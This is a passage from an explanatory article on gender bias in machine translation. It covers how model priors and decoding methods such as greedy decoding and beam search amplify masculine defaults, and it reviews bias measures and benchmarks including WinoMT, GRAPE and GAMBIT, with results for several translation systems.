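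The prior for "mechanic" favours the masculine by 4.3 bits, and the cue favours the feminine by 3 bits. If 1 bit of the prior exists because masculine words are more common overall, a developer who made masculine and feminine words equally common would reduce the prior to 3.3 bits, and the system would still favour the masculine.

### How gender passes from encoder to decoder

Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, measured something close to these two quantities in a French–English system. They used 3,394 sentences of the form "La boulangère a terminé son travail" ("The baker has finished her work"). French "son" agrees with "travail" and can mean either "his" or "her", so a system has to choose the English pronoun based on the subject. The system, trained on 4.8 million sentence pairs, produced the right pronoun for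 76% of subjects like "le boulanger" and 33% of subjects like "la boulangère".

The researchers tested whether the errors occur because information about the subject's gender is lost before it reaches the decoder, and found that it mostly gets there. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the subject's gender from the numbers that represent the other words in the sentence. The probes were right 88% of the time at the encoder's last layer and 86% at the decoder's last layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, probes can't show whether the decoder uses this information.

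The researchers therefore compared the system with a language model trained on only the English half of the same data. This model had access to "The baker has finished" but not to the French, so it serves as an estimate of the prior. Dividing the average probabilities they report for "his" by those for "her" gives these odds:

| French subject | Language model without the French | Translation system |
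|---|---|---|
| No gender marked ("l'artiste") | 6.8 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Masculine article and noun ("le boulanger") | 7.2 to 1 | 15.9 to 1 |
| Feminine article and noun ("la boulangère") | 7.2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Feminine article only ("la cinéaste") | 4.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

These results fit the prior-and-cue model well. Without a cue, the odds hardly change. "La boulangère" shifts them towards "her" by a factor of 5.6, too little to overcome a prior of 7.2 to 1 against "her". "La cinéaste" (the film-maker) is a slightly weaker cue, with a factor of 5.2, but its prior is also lower, so "her" comes out just ahead.

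Although "her" had the higher average probability across subjects like "la cinéaste", the system wrote it for only 32% of them. Some of its translations contained "its", "their" or no possessive, partly because some feminine job titles are also names of machines ("cafetière" can mean a coffee maker or a woman who runs a bar).

The prior also favors "his" more strongly than the overall pronoun counts would suggest. "His" was only twice as common as "her" in the training data, but about seven times as probable after most of these subjects. The difference in overall counts therefore accounts for roughly 1 bit of a prior of almost 3 bits, and the rest must come from the nouns and the wording of the sentence.

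Wisniewski and colleagues also propose a reason why the cue stays weak. When "his" is already probable, the loss on masculine sentences is small, and so are the adjustments that training makes. Because the system can predict most pronouns without the French subject, training does little to strengthen the link between the two. To check this, the researchers ran the trained system through one more training step and found that the encoder adjustments for masculine sentences were 65% to 77% as large as those for feminine ones.

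They then retrained the system with an extra penalty for confusing "his", "her" and "its". This raised accuracy on feminine subjects by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so weak training pressure is probably only part of the explanation. Noun rarity is another part. When a feminine noun was common enough to be a single unit in the system's vocabulary, "her" was more probable than "his" (0.32 against 0.23). When the system had to split the noun into three fragments, "his" was more probable (0.30 against 0.19).

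### From probabilities to words

If "he" has a probability of 57%, sampling (the weighted random draw) produces "he" for about 57 cashiers in 100. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, produces it for all 100.

Greedy decoding is sensible for any single sentence. If 57% of cashiers are men and the source gives no gender, always writing "he" is right 57% of the time, while sampling is right only 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²). But greedy decoding makes all its errors on women, whereas sampling makes equal numbers on women and men. For the female mechanic, whose masculine form has a probability of 71%, sampling is right 29% of the time and greedy decoding is never right.

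A setting called temperature (T) covers the range between the two. It raises the odds between any two words to the power of 1/T. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are, and as T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The cashier's odds of 4 to 3 give "he" a share of 57% at T = 1, 64% at T = 0.5 and 95% at T = 0.1. *SPAGBias* (2026), a test of the genders that language models associate with different places, describes the same effect in one model, which gave answers about men and women almost identical probabilities, but a low temperature widened the gap.

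Beam search looks for the most probable whole sentence. It keeps a fixed number of partial translations, extends each by one word, multiplies the probabilities and keeps only the best. With a beam of two, it keeps both "He" and "She" after the first step. Suppose that "is a cashier" then has a probability of 0.9 after "She" but only 0.6 after "He", because "works as a cashier" has the other 0.4. "She is a cashier" scores 0.43 × 0.9 = 0.39 and "He is a cashier" scores 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.34, so beam search chooses "she" where greedy decoding would have chosen "he". If the rest of the sentence is equally probable after either pronoun, beam search always chooses the more common pronoun.

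Beam search became the usual decoding method for dedicated translation systems. It is now rare in conversational language models, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers often switch these models to greedy decoding, which does not sample, for translation tests. *The power of Prompts* (2024) used greedy decoding for its language models and found that both they and dedicated systems chose masculine forms about 75% to 94% of the time when the English source gave no gender.

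### Two kinds of bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a model's output has a larger gender skew than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) introduced a way to measure it for models that label images, by comparing each activity's gender share in the training data with its share in the model's predictions. For a translated noun that leans masculine, the amplification is the masculine share in the output minus the masculine share in the corpus. It has two parts:

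output share − corpus share = (model's probability − corpus share) + (output share − model's probability)

Amplification by learning is the model's probability for a pronoun minus that pronoun's share in the corpus. Amplification by decoding is the pronoun's share in the output minus the model's probability. If "he" has a 57% share for "cashier" in the corpus, the model's probability for "he" is 62%, and greedy decoding produces "he" every time, the total amplification is 43 percentage points, 5 from learning and 38 from decoding.

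Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured average bias amplification on an image-labelling task as 3.2 percentage points in the model's probabilities and 9.7 points in its top predictions. When they corrected the probabilities so that their amplification fell to about zero, 6.7 points remained in the top predictions. About two thirds of the amplification in the top predictions therefore came from the model having to pick one answer.

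Amplification by learning is harder to explain, because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the corpus. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that its probabilities become too extreme. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification was related to a model's overconfidence, accuracy and capacity, and to the amount of training data. Amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict.

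In translation, Conti and colleagues' main system seems to have amplified the skew through learning, since its internal language model was more masculine than its training data. But in their second type of system, the internal language model was less masculine than the training data (63% to 64% against 68% to 72%). Differences of a few points may come from the method, because replacing the encoder's output with zeros gives the decoder an input that never occurred in training.

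### Sampling against beam search

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the effect of decoding on gender in translation from German to English. German has different words for "he" and "she", so the gender is usually clear from the source. Beam search normally produces much better translations than sampling, so a simple comparison could not separate its effect on gender from its effect on quality. The researchers matched the two at a BLEU score of 16.2 by using sampling with a fully trained system and beam search with a system that had gone through only a third of the training data, once.

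Recall is the share of a word's occurrences in the human translations that the system reproduced. For "she", recall was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search. For "her", it was 0.33 and 0.02. Recall for masculine pronouns was higher with beam search than with sampling. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced masculine pronouns with "she" or "her".

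Matching the BLEU scores meant that one system had much less training than the other. It may not yet have learned to use the German pronoun, which could explain some of the gap. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the decoding of fully trained systems. As the temperature fell from 1 towards 0, or when beam search replaced sampling, the pronouns shifted towards the gender that was more common in the training data. In translations from German and French into English, that gender was masculine.

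In translations into German, the shift was towards "sie", which shows that decoding favours the more frequent word, whichever gender that is. It doesn't mean that more women appeared in the text, because "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) reached a similar conclusion about translation in general. They found that the probabilities a system learns reproduce many statistics of its data well, while beam search departs from those statistics.

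Developers have a strong reason to accept this side effect, because searching for the most probable translation raised the score of Roberts and colleagues' fully trained system by 14 BLEU points. Some researchers, including Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) in *First the Worst*, have kept beam search but changed how it selects among candidate translations.

Nobody appears to have repeated the matched comparison on newer systems. The closest evidence comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), which sampled 128 translations of each test sentence from widely used systems. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations correctly made the mechanic female. When "they" replaced "she", all 128 made the mechanic male. The system had therefore used the pronoun,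 but not enough to make the correct form the more frequent one. A procedure that always chose the more frequent form would make this mechanic male every time.

In Ukrainian, 72 of the 128 translations of the same sentence had a female mechanic. Always choosing the more frequent form would therefore give the correct translation every time. Decoding this way exaggerates any lead in the probabilities, so a weak cue has no effect on the output unless it raises the probability of the correct form above one half, and then every translation is correct.

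### When decoding matters less

Decoding can amplify a skew only if the model gives each gender some probability. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5, a general language model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of stories with sampling at temperature 1 and only slightly more, 81.7%, with greedy decoding. Changes for individual occupations could be larger and partly cancel out in the overall percentages, because greedy decoding pushes some occupations towards men and others towards women.

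The gap between a model's probabilities and its output was large in diffusion language models, a newer kind of system that fills in the blanks of a text in any order. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a manager in a story being a woman, but its default procedure produced a female manager in only 21% of stories. At each step, the procedure proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. Whether it keeps a "he" or "she" therefore depends partly on the words proposed for other blanks, and a less probable pronoun is more likely to be discarded and its blank drawn again.

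A model can also amplify the feminine instead of the masculine. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found that the language model OLMo underrepresented women even more than its training text did, but that a version trained to follow instructions overrepresented them in most occupations. Changing the sampling settings made little difference, though none of the four settings they tried was greedy decoding. Gadhia and colleagues found that each stage of further training of this kind made a newer OLMo model more likely to treat a person as a woman. Lowering the temperature had the same effect, as expected when the feminine is already more probable.

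## Measuring bias when the source states no gender

When the source states no gender, bias appears only as a skew across many translations, so researchers need a standard for the proportions of masculine and feminine output. They disagree about which standard to use, and the same output can be biased by one standard and acceptable by another.

### Four standards for a good translation

A neutral translation leaves the person's gender as open as the source does. English allows this with "The person is a doctor", which Cho and colleagues prefer for Korean sentences without context. Neutrality is harder in languages with grammatical gender. French writers sometimes combine both forms in an inclusive spelling, such as "ingénieur.e" (engineer). *FairTranslate* (2025), an English–French test set, accepts the masculine, feminine and inclusive forms as equally valid when the English gives no cue.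 In longer texts, neutrality can lose information, because a system that neutralised every pronoun would also remove "she" from sentences whose context shows that the person is a woman.

Cho and colleagues consider an even split between masculine and feminine forms second best. If a system has to choose a gender, they would rather it guess at random than make the same hasty assumption each time.

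If labour statistics are the benchmark, a system's output can be uneven as long as it matches the workforce. Prates and colleagues argue that a translation tool will inevitably retain some of society's inequality but should not exaggerate it. If 80% of the people in a job are women, a system that writes "she" in 80% of the sentences about that job meets this standard, although it is 30 percentage points away from an even split.

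Popular perception is whether people think of a job as masculine or feminine, regardless of who does it. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compares translations with the results of a survey on this question. Perception is a poor standard of fairness because translations that reflected a sufficiently widespread prejudice would count as fair. It is more useful for diagnosing the causes of bias. If a system's output matches people's beliefs more closely than it matches employment figures, the make-up of the workforce can't fully explain that output.

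### The base-rate defence

Labour statistics also support an argument that a system is right to give a job the same gender every time. It has four premises:

1. The user needs a single translation, and the target language requires a gender.
2. The system knows the person's occupation and nothing else about them.
3. The people in the sentences have the same gender proportions as the workforce.
4. The best policy is the one that gives the fewest people the wrong gender.

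Suppose that 60% of the people in a profession are women. The table shows how three policies would handle sentences about 60 women and 40 men in that profession.

| Policy | Right | Women called "he" | Men called "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "she" | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Write "she" 60% of the time, at random | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Always choosing the majority gender is right more often (60%) than choosing each gender in proportion to its share (52%), as with greedy decoding and sampling for the cashiers. Farkas and Németh base their measure on this reasoning. They call a system that always picks the majority gender an optimal deterministic translator, and count as bias only the errors that such a system would have avoided.

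One objection is that if the system always writes "she", all the errors affect men. Tossing a coin produces the most errors of the three policies, but it is the only one that gives each man and each woman the same chance of getting the right pronoun. Someone who cares about equal treatment could reasonably accept ten more errors per hundred for that.

The system may also avoid guessing by offering more than one translation. Google Translate has offered both a feminine and a masculine translation for some languages since 2018. In 2020, Farkas and Németh found that this feature worked only for single sentences and only into English, and that translations of whole documents still used one gender per sentence. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, point out that the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of people whose gender is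 unstated. A sentence about a doctor, a nurse and a cleaner would need eight Spanish translations to cover every combination.

The third premise is doubtful too. A Hungarian sentence about an engineer might describe someone in Budapest or someone in California, where the workforce is different. Texts also don't mention workers in proportion to their numbers.

Even if all four premises held, they would justify only a system that chooses each job's majority gender. Such a system would write "she" for every job in which most workers are women, and researchers can check whether real systems do this.

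### Google Translate compared with the workforce

Prates and colleagues took their 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also publishes the percentage of women in many of them. In the average occupation, 35.9% of workers were women. Averaged over all occupations and the 12 source languages, 11.8% of the English translations had a feminine pronoun, 58.9% had a masculine one and 15.9% had a neutral one. The researchers could not extract a pronoun from the rest.

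| Field | Women in the US workforce | Translated with "she" | Translated with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education and libraries | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% |

In healthcare support, women outnumber men by almost seven to one, yet Google Translate used "he" more often than "she". In construction, it used "she" more often than women's share of the workforce would predict. The share of "she" varied much less between fields than women's share of jobs does. Prates and colleagues conclude that the two are uncorrelated, which seems too strong, because "she" was most common in their results for healthcare and education, where most workers are women.

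The share of "she" varied widely by source language. It was about 34% from Finnish and Hungarian, 4% from Malay and zero from Japanese. Most translations from Basque were neutral, and more than a third had no pronoun the researchers could identify. Translation quality was poor for several of these languages, so the averages reflect other failures as well as gender choices.

Comparing 11.8% with 35.9% is also an unfair test of the base-rate defence. Under that defence, a system should choose the majority gender for each job, so if ten jobs each had 36% women, it would write "he" for all ten. A fair test has to look at the jobs in which women are the majority.

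In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate sentences such as "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor") into English, covering 742 Hungarian occupations. They compared each pronoun in the output with the occupation's majority gender in the 2011 Hungarian census and, where they could match the occupation, in US labour data from the same year. To measure popular perception, they asked 1,000 Hungarian adults to rate jobs on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. Each person rated 20 of 100 jobs, which gave 200 ratings per job.

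| Reference | Female-majority or feminine jobs translated with "he" | Male-majority or masculine jobs translated with "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 67% | 14% |
| US workforce | 73% | 22% |
| Perception in Hungary (100 jobs) | 50% | 4.5% |

The base-rate defence therefore fails for this system. For jobs where most workers were women, always choosing the majority gender would have produced "she" every time, but Google Translate produced "he" for at least two thirds of them. The system also made errors against men. With Hungarian data, the building industry had the highest average bias score of any sector, mainly because the system wrote "she" for jobs that men mostly do.

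The pronouns in the translations matched people's perceptions of the jobs more closely than they matched employment data. Of the 100 jobs in the survey, 20 were given a pronoun that conflicted with respondents' perceptions, and 30 were given one that conflicted with the Hungarian census. Perceptions and census data often agree, so a small number of jobs accounts for the difference. Only a fifth of respondents had based their ratings on how many men and women do the work, and many had considered the physical abilities it requires.

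Farkas and Németh also score the size of each error. For a given job, their bias score is:

B = (system's error − optimal error) / optimal error

The error is the percentage of workers whose gender differs from the chosen pronoun. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, so "she" has an error of 27 and "he" has an error of 73. The score is the chosen pronoun's error minus the lower of the two errors, divided by the lower error. Google Translate chose "he", so its score is (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7. The score has no upper limit, because the lower error shrinks as the majority gender's share of a job grows. The highest score in the study was 173, which corresponds to a job where only about 0.6% of workers have the gender Google Translate chose.

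Any of these scores is unreliable if each job is tested with only one sentence. Farkas and Németh show that dropping the Hungarian article "egy" or capitalizing the first letter of the sentence could switch the English pronoun, even though neither change alters the meaning.

*Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) later tested translation from Turkish and found even fewer feminine pronouns. Google used "she" for 1.1% of occupations, Amazon for 1.2%, Microsoft for 3.8% and Systran for 5.1%. By comparison, women made up about 32% of workers in Turkey and 47% in the United States. Despite their strong masculine default, the systems consistently used "she" for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians.

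### An index that needs no labour statistics

Cho and colleagues wanted to compare translation services without assuming that output should resemble the workforce. They combined 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions, such as "kind", with two pronouns and two levels of politeness, which gave 4,236 Korean sentences. For any set of these sentences, they calculate:

P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

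Here p_w is the share of translations with a feminine word such as "she", p_m is the share with a masculine word, and p_n is the neutral share. P is 1 if every translation is neutral and 0 if every translation has the same gender. With no neutral translations, P is at most 0.5, which it reaches when feminine and masculine words are equally common.

With the informal pronoun "kyay", 20.25% of Google Translate's output was feminine and none was neutral. The remaining 79.75% was masculine, so P = √(0.2025 × 0.7975) = 0.40.

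The researchers grouped the sentences into seven overlapping sets: informal, formal, impolite, polite, negative, positive and occupational. The translation gender bias index is the average of the seven P values, and a higher score is supposed to mean less bias.

| Sentence set | Google Translate | Naver Papago | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal pronoun | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.175 |
| Formal pronoun | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
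| Occupations | 0.255 | 0.221 | 0.124 |
| Average of all seven sets | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.118 |

Google Translate turned the formal pronoun "ku salam" ("the person") into a masculine word in more than 99% of sentences and never into a feminine one, although it had often translated "kyay" as "she" with the same jobs and descriptions. Cho and colleagues suspect that formal texts, such as news articles and technical reports, are mostly about men. The polite verb ending made little difference.

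The index has a serious weakness. It pools all the sentences in a set before calculating the shares, so systems that behave very differently can get the same score. Suppose a set contains 50 jobs with a feminine stereotype and 50 with a masculine one. A system that chooses "he" or "she" at random for each job writes "she" about half the time and scores about 0.5. A system that always follows the stereotype also writes "she" for half the jobs and scores 0.5. A third system, which gives a neutral translation for a quarter of the jobs and "he" for the rest, scores √0.25, which is also 0.5.

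Cho and colleagues recognised part of this problem, so they distinguished volume skew from noun-specific skew and also examined individual translations. Google Translate had the highest score for occupations, but its choices followed stereotypes, with "he" for engineers and professors and "she" for hairdressers and fashion designers. Papago scored lower, although it often made researchers and engineers women and people in cooking jobs men. Cho and colleagues guessed that its developers had modified it to reduce bias. The index alone would make Google Translate appear less biased about occupations than Papago, even though Papago contradicted more stereotypes.

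Calculating P separately for each job would distinguish the two systems. The system that follows every stereotype would score 0 for each job, and the coin-tossing system would score close to 0.5. The calculation requires many sentences per job, and Cho and colleagues had only four.

### Comparing each job with a reference distribution

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a test set, GAMBIT, large enough to measure bias for each occupation separately. It has 9,805 short English texts in which a person's occupation is clear but their gender is not. The texts cover all 436 detailed categories of the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, with an average of 22.5 texts per category. The researchers first searched more than 250,000 real texts, but these covered only 43 categories, so they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write stories, news reports, statements,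 conversations and presentations. Experts in gender studies and sociology then removed the unsuitable ones.

Their measure, GRAPE (Gender Ratio Probabilities), compares the share of one gender in the output with its share in a chosen reference distribution. For masculine forms:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share in output − masculine share in reference) / masculine share in reference

A score of 0 means the output matches the reference, and 1 means masculine forms are twice as common as expected. The lowest possible score, −1, means there are no masculine forms. The feminine version, GRAPE-F, works the same way. The researchers used two references: an even split, and labour data for France or Greece. They left out translations that kept the gender open, which made up less than 15% on average.

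Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. Measured against an even split between masculine and feminine forms, the GRAPE-M scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, which means that between 79% and 98.5% of the gendered translations were masculine. In French, most systems produced masculine forms nearly twice as often as expected from labour data.

The breakdown by stereotype is more informative. The researchers grouped occupations using ratings of how masculine or feminine people considered them, which the psychologist Shinar published in 1975. Converting the French scores back into percentages gives the share of masculine forms:

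| System | Masculine stereotype | Neutral | Feminine stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98.0% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5% | 93.0% | 38.5% |
| M2M100 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71.0% |
| NLLB-1.3B | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |

The systems translated neutral jobs as masculine almost as often as jobs with a masculine stereotype, as a masculine default would produce. If they had relied only on stereotypes, about half of the neutral jobs should have come out masculine. But a default that ignored the noun could not explain why the masculine share fell by 27 to 55 percentage points between neutral and feminine-stereotyped jobs. The output shows both the masculine default and the stereotyping that Cho and colleagues described, and a single average would hide one of them.

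On average, the systems gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80% of the texts, and 293 of them the same gender every time. Only about 30 were masculine in 30% to 70% of the texts. Changing the format and content of the text seldom changed the gender. This is consistent with decoding that turns a moderate leaning toward one gender into a uniform choice, although the researchers didn't compare decoding methods.

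These results also contradict the base-rate defence. Most systems used the masculine for French administrative and specialised secretaries more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of these secretaries were women in 2023. As in the Hungarian study, the output matched stereotypes slightly more closely than employment figures. The stereotype ratings were half a century old, so the systems may reflect outdated views, or those views may have changed little.

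The study relied heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the English texts, identified the gender in the translations and was one of the six systems tested. Errors in its gender labels are unlikely to have caused the results, because it identified both the occupation and the gender correctly in 98% of French and 99% of Greek validation texts. The artificial English texts are a greater concern, since nobody knows how closely they resemble what people translate.

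### Translating from Basque

Murillo and colleagues applied GRAPE to 15 systems in March 2026, including general language models from 2025. They used GPT-4o to translate Stanovsky and colleagues' English test sentences into Basque, then corrected the translations by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Sentences that had differed only in "he" and "she" became identical in Basque, and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences about 78 occupations.

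The systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one system, which had no French version, also translated them into French. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the occupations from the translations. It did so correctly in 95.5% of a manually checked sample. The researchers determined each occupation's gender from the article or the noun's ending and compared the results with July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

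Every system favoured masculine forms overall. Choices for individual occupations followed employment to some extent, as shown by the correlation between the gender proportions in the translations and those in the workforce:

| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3B) | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
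| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.158 |

Even GPT-5's correlation of 0.487 means that employment accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between jobs (0.487² = 0.24). A low correlation can also have causes other than gender associations. For example, a model that interprets a Basque job title poorly can't connect it with what it has learned about the job. Latxa, a version of Llama with further training on Basque, has a correlation into Spanish almost twice that of the original at the larger model size.

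A high correlation wouldn't show that the output was balanced either. If a system made 10% of housekeepers and 1% of mechanics feminine, its output would correlate with women's share of each job, but nearly all the translations would still be masculine. The GRAPE scores measure how far the masculine forms exceeded their expected share. The table gives the published scores across all the systems for the five female-dominated occupations with the highest masculine bias, and the percentages of masculine translations they imply.

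| Occupation | Women in the Basque workforce | GRAPE-M, Spanish | Implied masculine share, Spanish | GRAPE-M, French | Implied masculine share, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 24.6 | 90% |
| tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 12.5 | 99% |
| receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 7.9 | 95% |
| cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 104% | 6.6 | 100% |
| hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 5.9 | 95% |

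The Spanish score for "cashier" can't be correct. Men are 13.2% of cashiers, so even if every translation were masculine, the score would be (1 − 0.132)/0.132, or 6.6. Murillo and colleagues describe GRAPE the same way as the paper that introduced it, so either the score or the employment figure probably contains an error. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the score would be close to the maximum in any case.

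Housekeepers have the most extreme scores in the table because GRAPE divides by the expected share, and only 3.5% of housekeepers are men. Their implied masculine share is actually the lowest of any job in the table. The same Spanish translations have a GRAPE-F of about −0.85, because feminine forms can't fall more than 100% below expectation. A plain difference in percentage points would be about 82 for either gender and easier to compare between jobs.

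Feminine forms were rarely more common than expected. Only ten cases had a GRAPE-F above 1, and most were translation errors or ambiguous words. For example, one system translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the name of the police force, which is grammatically feminine. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine, with scores of 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French. Both scores are fairly close to zero, so translations of "nurse" roughly matched the workforce, while other jobs that women mostly do became masculine.

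Several of the language models ran at temperature 0. Murillo and colleagues note that people normally use such models at higher temperatures, so the models' translations would vary more in practice. The test sentences also follow fixed patterns and may not represent ordinary writing.

The researchers also tested translation into Basque, using 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. Basque usually doesn't mark gender, so they compared translation quality between the two versions. Most differences were not statistically significant. Batua, a Basque translation service, did better with masculine Spanish sentences, and NLLB-200 did slightly better with feminine English ones.

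### When other words suggest a gender

Prates and colleagues also translated sentences that used one of 21 adjectives instead of an occupation. The translations used "she" more often than "he" for "shy" and "happy", and never used "she" for "guilty", although there were only about a dozen translated sentences per adjective. When Farkas and Németh added "good" or "bad" to their sentences about jobs, the occupation influenced the pronoun more than the adjective did.

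Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and colleagues (2024), in *You Shall Know a Word's Gender by the Company it Keeps*, compared a translation system with people. They collected 892 English sentences from news, web pages and Wikipedia that mention someone without stating their gender. When translating these into German, DeepL used a masculine noun for the person in 75% of the sentences and a feminine noun in 6.6%. The rest were neutral or mistranslated.

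For the comparison, the researchers chose 60 sentences with a wider mix of genders in DeepL's output. These contained 49 nouns, such as "mechanic", "therapist" and "friend". The researchers asked 22 people of different genders and native languages which gender they associated with each noun, first on its own and then in the sentence. Participants could choose female, male, non-binary or no gender.

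| | People, noun alone | People, in a sentence | DeepL, noun alone | DeepL, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 58% | 58% | 96% | 82% |
| Female | 19% | 28% | 4% | 18% |
| Non-binary | 3% | 1% | – | – |
| No gender | 19% | 13% | – | – |

People also leaned towards men, but much less than DeepL did. They responded more to context too: on average, a participant changed their answer for 44% of the nouns after seeing the sentence, while DeepL changed its translation for 17%. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers had chosen sentences in which the gender in DeepL's translations varied.

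Context sometimes influenced people and DeepL in opposite directions. When a headline described a massage therapist "jailed for sexually assaulting clients", people thought of a man, but DeepL used the feminine form. When a therapist gave the narrator dating advice in another sentence, people thought of a woman, but DeepL used the masculine form.

The study also shows that popular perception is an unstable standard. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Average agreement between two participants was only 0.18 for nouns on their own and rose to 0.36 when they saw the sentences. Agreement between DeepL and a participant rose from 0.13 to 0.28, so DeepL agreed with the average participant not much less than participants agreed with one another. A survey average, like the one Farkas and Németh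 used, can hide a lot of disagreement.

*ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compares how an occupation and another word that suggests a gender affect ChatGPT's translations. The researchers first had ChatGPT translate 50 simple sentences about occupations from Bengali into English on ten different days. It always wrote "he" for 29 occupations, "she" for 11 and "he/she" for 6, and its choice varied for the other 4. The researchers then repeated the test once in five more languages with help from native speakers.

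| Source language | "he" | "she" | "he/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

ChatGPT never used singular "they" in its English translations, though Ghosh and Caliskan consider it the correct translation. Given English sentences such as "They are a doctor", it translated "they" with a Bengali plural pronoun, which made the sentence ungrammatical. It also tended to use the respectful Bengali pronoun "tini" for men and a less respectful one for women in the same job, so its choice of pronoun still varied with gender even though Bengali pronouns have no gender.

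The researchers then wrote 64 Bengali passages, one for each combination of eight activities and eight jobs. In each passage, a person wakes up, does the activity and goes to work, and the last sentence gives the person's job. When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for all eight jobs, including doctor and engineer. For other activities, such as brushing teeth, it used "he" for the doctor and engineer and "she" for the nurse.

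Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that associations with activities can override associations with occupations. The activity always came before the job, so its position may have contributed, and reversing the order would have tested this. Even so, changing only the activity changed the doctor from male to female in the translation. A score for how strongly "doctor" is tied to "he" therefore can't predict the translation by itself, because a verb such as "cook" can have a pronoun association too.

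## Measuring bias when the source states the gender

When a pronoun in the source indicates someone's gender, a translation with the other gender is wrong, so researchers can count errors without first agreeing on a reference distribution. Interpreting the count is harder, because a system can get the gender right without relying on the source pronoun.

### WinoMT

Most of this research uses WinoMT, the test set that Stanovsky and colleagues assembled in 2019 from two earlier collections of English sentences, Winogender and WinoBias. A typical sentence mentions two people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" goes through three steps:

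1. The system translates the sentence. Suppose the Spanish has "el doctor" and "la enfermera".
2. A program called fast_align matches the words of the two sentences and pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor".
3. Another program, which analyses word forms, labels "el doctor" as masculine.

The test set labels "her" as referring to the doctor, so the expected gender is feminine and this translation counts as an error. The nurse's gender is unspecified, so "la enfermera" doesn't affect the score. Scoring doesn't require reference translations, so testing new systems and languages takes little work.

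Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a masculine cue, 1,822 have a feminine one and 240 have a neutral pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation has the expected gender.
- ΔG is the score for men minus the score for women.
- ΔS is the score for pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score for anti-stereotypical ones, with US labour statistics determining the stereotype.

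ΔG and ΔS use F1 scores, which combine recall and precision. For men, recall is the share of men whom the system translated as masculine, and precision is the share of its masculine translations that refer to men. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a system translated everyone as masculine, its recall for men would be 100% and its precision 50%, so its F1 score would be 67%. Its score for women would be 0, so ΔG would be 67.

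The table shows three imaginary systems that ignore the pronoun, tested on equal numbers of men and women and of pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

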